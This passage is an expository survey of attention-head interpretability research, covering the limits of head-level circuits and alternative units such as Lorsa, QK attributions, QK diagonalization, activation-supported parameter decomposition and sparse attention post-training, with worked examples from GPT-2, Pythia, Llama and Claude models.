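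Researchers would also catch this case if they required the circuit to match the model's predictions instead of getting the right answer. They would still miss parts whose effects cancel out when removed together. An average over prompts can also hide failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, showed that the circuit for the name task can fail systematically on ordinary inputs.

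### The case for circuits made of heads

None of this makes head-level circuits useless, and they have real advantages over the alternatives. One is cost. Heads are already part of the model, so researchers don't have to train a dictionary before they can start. Approximate patching methods score every head with a few passes through the model, and ACC++ traces a circuit from a single forward pass. Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features in only one of their models, mainly because the others would have needed a new autoencoder for every layer. (Testing connections one at a time is slower: the circuit searches in the Pythia study took about 736 GPU-hours.)

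Head-level explanations also transfer easily between models. Any transformer has attention heads, so a researcher can look for induction heads or name movers in a new model without matching up two learned dictionaries. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed the name circuit through training and across Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the algorithm stayed much the same although the individual heads changed.

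The strongest argument that these circuits explain how a model does a task is that they lead to correct predictions. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions right. Merullo and colleagues compared its circuit for this task with the name circuit and adjusted four heads in the middle layers to behave as they do on the name task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed their behaviour as the name circuit predicts. This success would be hard to explain if the roles in the diagram were just labels.

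When researchers study only one task, a head's other jobs also matter less than they may seem to. Head 10.2 can copy digits, but the sentence about Mary and John contains none, so the head is probably not doing that job there. A description based on one task can therefore be accurate for that task even though the head is polysemantic. Relying on that description becomes risky when someone removes or edits the head and expects the model's behaviour on other tasks to stay the same.

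Even the phantom specialisation result partly supports head-level explanations. The connections varied from run to run, but the core consistently included the heads known to copy repeated sequences. In Pythia-1.4B, it included all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern. Many of the connections that appeared in only one frequency band came from heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely. The simpler claim that induction heads do the copying was correct for every frequency band.

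### Which claims hold up?

It's safe to say that the 26 heads in the name circuit matter on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues showed this with ablation and patching. ACC++, which works quite differently from patching, found circuits that overlap strongly with those from patching. Descriptions of some individual steps are also well supported on these sentences, such as the claim that head 9.9 copies the name it attends to.

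Showing that these heads are *the* mechanism is much harder. Repeated searches would have to find the same parts, and the circuit would have to pass tests across name orders and wordings, as well as worst-case ablations of everything outside it. The explanation would also have to include the MLP layers and the signals that pass between heads. The existing circuit is better understood as a summary of the main steps, and different signals can drive the same step in different sentences.

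Heads 9.7 and 10.2 do jobs besides the name task. Researchers had to examine the heads on pronouns, digits and web addresses to discover this, because experiments limited to the name task could not have revealed it. The heads may have other jobs that nobody has looked for.

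## What could replace the head as the unit of analysis?

One head can do several jobs and several heads can share one, so a better unit would have to cut across the boundaries between heads. It would have to do four things:

- separate the jobs of a single head, so that the line width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 becomes three units
- join the parts of a job that several heads share
- add up, together with the other units, to the output of the original layer
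- explain why the model attends to one token and not another

A method can also split a head into too many parts. Luger and colleagues expect a good method to leave the answer selection head whole, because it probably has a single role even though many features drive its attention.

Multitoken transcoders and sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs both take the model's attention patterns as given. A unit needs its own queries and keys to explain the patterns as well.

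### Thousands of small heads

He and colleagues built units of this kind. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), trains a much wider attention layer to imitate the original one. Each Lorsa unit $h$ is a small attention head:

1. It computes an attention pattern $A^h(t,s)$ from queries and keys, as an ordinary head does.
2. It reads a single number from each source token, $v^h_s = w^h_v \cdot x_s$, where a head in Llama-3.1-8B reads 128.
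3. It takes the weighted sum $z^h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^h(t,s)\,v^h_s$, which measures how active the unit is at the destination.
4. The layer keeps only the $K$ most active units at each token and adds up their outputs, $z^h_t\,w^h_o$.

Each unit writes along a fixed direction $w^h_o$, so only the strength of its output, $z^h_t$, varies. Training reduces the squared difference between the sum of the units' outputs and the original layer's output. Since $z^h_t$ is a sum over source tokens, a researcher can see how much each token contributed to it.

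| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate sets of QK weights | 96 | 256 |
| Units active at each token ($K$) | 64 | 128 |

Units share QK weights, in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama, because giving each unit its own full set would take too many computing resources. He and colleagues tried making the QK circuits smaller instead, but the imitation became much worse once queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads.

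The units in a group attend to exactly the same tokens, so a group is almost an ordinary head whose output directions can switch on and off separately. They often have related functions, but in some groups He and colleagues saw no clear relation. In those groups, Lorsa has separated the units' outputs but not the causes of their attention, so a researcher who wants to explain the attention pattern still has to deal with a polysemantic head.

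### What the units do

In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found units for induction, succession, acronyms, copy suppression and attending to the first token. Many are narrower than the heads they resemble. For example, one induction unit handles last names, another handles abbreviations and a third handles Italian text. In Llama-3.1-8B, some units make every later token in a passage attend to words on a single theme, such as the presidency, which may keep the topic available for later predictions.

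To compare Lorsa with SAEs of the same size, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write an explanation of each unit or feature from a few texts, then use it to predict activity on other texts. They repeated the test with predictions of which source tokens contributed to that activity. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons across Pythia's layers and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa units are therefore about as easy to explain as SAE features, and each unit also has its own attention pattern.

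The most detailed example is how Llama-3.1-8B handles "36+62=". Six units move information about the two numbers to the last token, three for each number.

| Number | First unit responds to | Second unit responds to | Third unit responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 27 to 43 | Last digit 4, 5 or 6 | Last digit 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 38 to 63 | 55 to 99 | Last digit 2 |

Both last-digit units respond to the first number only if it ends in 6, and 36 is the only such number from 27 to 43. The second number must be between 55 and 63 and end in 2, so it can only be 62. No single unit represents 36 or 62, but each unit's contribution is easy to describe, so this is closer to division of labour than to an arbitrary code.

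The descriptions are still approximate. On ordinary text, the unit for a last digit of 6, 7 or 8 mostly attends to numbers ending in 7 and only sometimes to those ending in 6. The unit for a last digit of 2 responds in subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2, and in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12. These two conditions are similar enough to count as one job, but they show that a unit with a one-dimensional output doesn't always respond to a single simple condition.

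### A quarter of the units, or half?

He et al. report that about 25% of Lorsa units in Pythia-160M are spread over several of the original heads, but the share is about half in the more detailed analysis in their appendix.

To find out which heads a unit comes from, they express each original head's output as a combination of the units' output directions, which gives each head a share in each unit. They then count how many heads it takes to account for more than 90% of the unit.

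| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa units |
|---|---|
| One | About 1/2 |
| Two | About 1/4 |
| Three | About 1/8 |
| More than three | About 1/8 |

The 25% figure matches the share of units that need three or more heads. Including units that need two heads raises the share to half. The share also depends on the threshold, since a unit that gets 91% of its output from one head counts as belonging to that head, while one that gets 89% counts as spread over two.

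Neither figure measures attention superposition directly. One unit handles induction for the word "you" and draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, both induction heads. If both heads copy "you" for the same reason, one unit can describe them even if they are merely redundant.

In another experiment, He and colleagues fixed Lorsa's QK weights to those of the original heads, so that each unit could use only one original head's attention pattern. The share of the output's variance that Lorsa failed to explain rose from 11.2% to 12.4%. They conclude that Lorsa normally learns something the original QK weights don't contain. But the increase is small, so the original patterns seem to work nearly as well as the learned ones. When a unit draws on several heads, those heads probably attend to much the same tokens, as redundant heads would.

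### Replacing the whole model

An attention layer is only part of a computation. *Circuit Tracing*, an earlier Anthropic project, replaced a model's MLP layers with transcoders and traced how their features influence one another on a given prompt. It kept the attention patterns fixed, so it couldn't explain them.

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Lorsa, filled this gap by combining Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. According to *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia now lets users trace prompts through such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. This replacement model has about 16,000 Lorsa units per layer, with 64 active at each token. The graph shows Lorsa units and transcoder features as separate kinds of node, and lists the query and key features that contribute most to each Lorsa unit's attention. Neuronpedia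 illustrates this with a well-known example in which a model has to infer Austin from Dallas.

A graph like this describes the original model only as well as the replacement matches it. Earlier work by He and colleagues replaced every layer of a two-layer transformer and recovered its induction circuit, but in a deeper model the errors of each layer pass into the next. Anthropic abandoned multitoken transcoders for tracing because of such accumulated errors. Lorsa's errors tend to be large on the same tokens as those of SAEs and to point in similar directions, so both methods seem to miss some of the same computation. Neuronpedia's announcement doesn't include a figure for how closely the complete model matches Qwen's predictions.

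### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

Researchers can also explain attention without replacing the layer. Kamath and colleagues use SAEs to write the residual stream at each token as a sum of features, plus a constant bias and whatever the SAE misses:

$$x_t = \sum_i a_i(t)\,f_i + b + e_t$$

Here $f_i$ is a feature's direction and $a_i(t)$ is its activation. If we substitute this into the formula for a head's attention score and multiply out, we get

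$$\text{score}(t,s) = \sum_{i,j} a_i(t)\,a_j(s)\,\big(f_i^\top W_{QK}\,f_j\big) + \text{terms that involve } b \text{ or } e.$$

Each term in the first sum is a QK attribution, the contribution of one query feature paired with one key feature. The terms add up exactly to the head's score, and the SAE's errors appear as separate terms. But there can be many terms. If 100 features are active at each token, there are 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of tokens.

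Often a few kinds of query-key feature pair dominate. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sue". Two kinds of match direct attention to the earlier "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for "the token after Mary", and query and key features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. Pairs that combine a feature from one match with a feature from the other contribute little, so the head is checking at least two things independently. Both checks are part of the same job, finding the right name.

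Kamath and colleagues also used the method to explain how the model answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The heads that fetch the answer's letter attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when query features indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, the model's answer changed accordingly. They could not trace how the model identified the correct option, because the SAE's errors obscured the earlier steps.

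A third case suggests that heads can still be useful units. Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow, or whether it is red. In both cases, similar information moved from "banana" to the colour word, so the features at "banana" didn't explain why the model answered "Yes" to one question and "No" to the other. However, different heads moved the information. "Concordance heads" attended from "yellow" to "banana", while "discordance heads" attended from "red" to "banana". The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

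When the researchers changed the query from yellow to red, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer flipped to "No". A list of feature pairs would show banana with yellow in one text and 5 with 23 in another. Saying that the head checks whether two things fit together is shorter and covers both cases. Nobody yet knows how many kinds of things these heads can check.

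QK attributions explain attention scores, but not how tokens compete in the softmax. The researchers can also calculate attributions for the competing tokens, but they have no automatic way to find which of those tokens matter.

### Learning the pairs directly

SAE features describe the residual stream, and nothing in their training makes each query feature interact with only a few key features. Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn features for which this is true, with a method they call QK diagonalization. One encoder turns a head's query into a list of query features, and another turns its key into a list of key features. The first query feature interacts only with the first key feature, the second with the second, and so on:

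$$\text{score}(t,s) \approx \sum_i \phi_i(q_t)\,\psi_i(k_s)$$

With 100 features active on each side, there are at most 100 pairs to examine instead of 10,000. Training makes the resulting attention pattern resemble the original while keeping few features active.

In preliminary experiments where each feature was a single number, Jermyn and colleagues had trouble getting the error below about a quarter of the variance while keeping the number of active features well below the number of dimensions in the head. A description with about as many active features as the head has dimensions isn't much of a simplification.

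About a thousand induction features also accounted for nearly all of the effect, including some quite specific ones, such as one for surnames and one for syllables in words that start with C or K. The remaining features contributed almost nothing, however many the researchers added. When they trained on several heads at once, many of these extra features were active but cancelled one another out.

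Jermyn and colleagues suspect that a reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs can't reproduce how real attention patterns form, and they moved on to features with several dimensions. Lorsa's results are consistent with this. When He and colleagues shrank the QK circuits, the result was worse, even though they kept the total number of parameters fixed by using more independent circuits.

### Tying pieces of weights to features

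Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves, but they demonstrated it only on a four-layer model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, present a method for larger models called Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). It also represents a weight matrix with pieces that each read along one direction $v_c$ and write along another direction $u_c$:

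$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c \cdot x_t)\,u_c$$

The gate $g_{t,c}$ is 1 if the piece is active at token $t$ and 0 otherwise. Alongside the pieces, ASPD trains a sparse dictionary on the residual stream and assigns one dictionary feature to each piece. A piece is active exactly when its feature is. This constraint reduces the number of possible ways to split the matrix. Training also compares the pieces' output directly with that of the original matrix, so the learning signal doesn't have to pass back through the later layers.

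Cao and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of the pieces by giving a language model five texts, four on which one piece was active and a fifth taken from a different piece. The judging model had to find the odd one out, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The comparison covered one attention output matrix, in Qwen-3-8B, and two matrices from MLP layers. On the attention matrix, the judging model succeeded 57% of the time with ASPD and 22% with adversarial decomposition. It succeeded 60% of the time with pieces from a transcoder, so ASPD's advantage may come from training sparse features on each matrix's own output more than from anything specific to ASPD.

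They also split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the name circuit. In induction head 5.5, they found a query piece for names and a key piece for tokens that follow names. Removing the two pieces suppressed the head's induction pattern. Removing another pair from S-Inhibition head 8.6 greatly reduced the attention that helps the model rule out the repeated name.

These pieces describe the heads' workings in more detail than the label "induction head" does, but they don't fully explain them. In the sentence about Mary and John, a token follows each name, so a key piece for "token after a name" can't identify which name was repeated. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't find a separate piece for "token after John".

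ASPD also drops the requirement that the output stay the same when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed. Cao and colleagues found that training with this requirement had mixed or negative effects. Without it, the pieces can match the matrix's output but fail Bushnaq and colleagues' strictest test of whether they reflect the model's own computation. The successful edits to heads 5.5 and 8.6 are some evidence that the pieces do reflect it, but only for those pairs on that task.

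### When the right unit is too big to read

Luger and colleagues object that units with a single output direction split up behaviours that belong together. Lorsa's separate induction units for last names, abbreviations and Italian are an example. Such narrow units can help when analysing a single prompt, since "induction for *you*" is more informative than "induction". But a catalogue of thousands of them would make it hard to see that one rule covers them all.

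Giving units more output directions would address this, but the QK side is harder. Luger and colleagues suspect that some heads can't be rebuilt from smaller heads that each compare tokens along one dimension. The softmax may explain why. Suppose a head looks for a token that is both a name and the start of a sentence, and each property adds 4 to the score. Of ten tokens, A has both properties, B is only a name, C only starts a sentence, and the other seven have neither.

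| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head that checks both properties | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A small head that looks for names | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| A small head that looks for sentence starts | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Average of the two small heads | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The original head clearly picks out A, while the two small heads together give about half their attention to B and C. Larger scores wouldn't solve this, because A would still tie with B in one small head and with C in the other. To pick out A, a single softmax has to receive both scores.

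If the right unit compares tokens along two to six dimensions, researchers can probably interpret it, since they have already described features of about that size. If it needs nearly all of a head's 64 or 128 dimensions, finding the unit wouldn't be enough to understand it. Luger and colleagues note that researchers have little experience with units that large, and they would like to see even one described in full. The answer selection head is a candidate for such a description.

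In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

### Why so many learned features go unused

Another, more practical problem with learned dictionaries for attention is that many of their features never activate, which wastes computation and memory. He et al. found that most of their Lorsa units were inactive, as were most features in their SAEs for attention outputs. SAEs of the same size for MLP outputs or the residual stream had few inactive features when properly configured.

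*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* links this to the shape of the outputs. It measures how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively uses. If $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four instead makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6, or 64% of the available dimensions. In several families of models, the effective rank of attention outputs is around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the dimensions are enough to recover 99% of the attention layer's contribution to the model's predictions, while recovering the same share for an MLP layer takes 95%.

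A dictionary usually starts with random directions, many of which point largely into dimensions that the attention outputs hardly use. Starting all the directions inside the part of the space that the outputs do use, together with a change in the training algorithm, reduced the share of dead features in a million-feature SAE from 87% to less than 1%. A similar change gave Lorsa fewer dead units and a lower error.

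This mostly answers the objection that dictionaries waste their features on attention layers, though it doesn't show that the revived features are the right units. The cause of the dead features is also uncertain, because the evidence linking them to low effective rank is a correlation across layers. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* suggests that attention superposition lowers the effective rank by making heads write into overlapping subspaces. But redundant heads would overlap too, so low rank doesn't distinguish superposition from redundancy.

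### Changing the model instead

These methods all search for better units in a finished model. Another option is to train the model further so that its attention becomes simpler. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to every connection between a destination token and a source token in every head. When a gate is closed, no information moves along that connection. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss close to a chosen target.

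In GPT-2 small, about 0.22% of the connections stayed open, which is fewer than ten per head in a text of 64 tokens. The target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. In OLMo-7B, a larger open model, 0.44% stayed open, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25 originally. OLMo-7B also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks.

The sparser models are easier to analyse. Draye and colleagues had GPT-2 copy a sequence of letters and counted how many heads they needed to keep to explain 90% of its preference for the right letter. The original model needed 61 heads and the sparse one 9. Across several tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads.

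They also trained transcoders on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and traced which heads carry the influence of one feature on another. The sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average and 16.1 times fewer connections between tokens to account for 90% of that influence. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the link between the features for "large" and the prediction "small", while the original model needed more than forty.

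Some of the heads that dropped out may have had no real role in the task. The gates act after the softmax, so a head in the sparse model can close all of them and write nothing, while an ordinary head always has to attend somewhere. Closing the gates removes stray contributions that researchers would otherwise have to trace.

The sparse model's heads may also do different jobs from the original model's heads, because further training may have moved a job from many heads into a few. We therefore can't tell from the sparse model whether those many heads were redundant or in superposition. The penalty applies to the number of open connections, not the number of jobs, so a head can still join the pieces of a split word in one text and the pieces of a split year in another.
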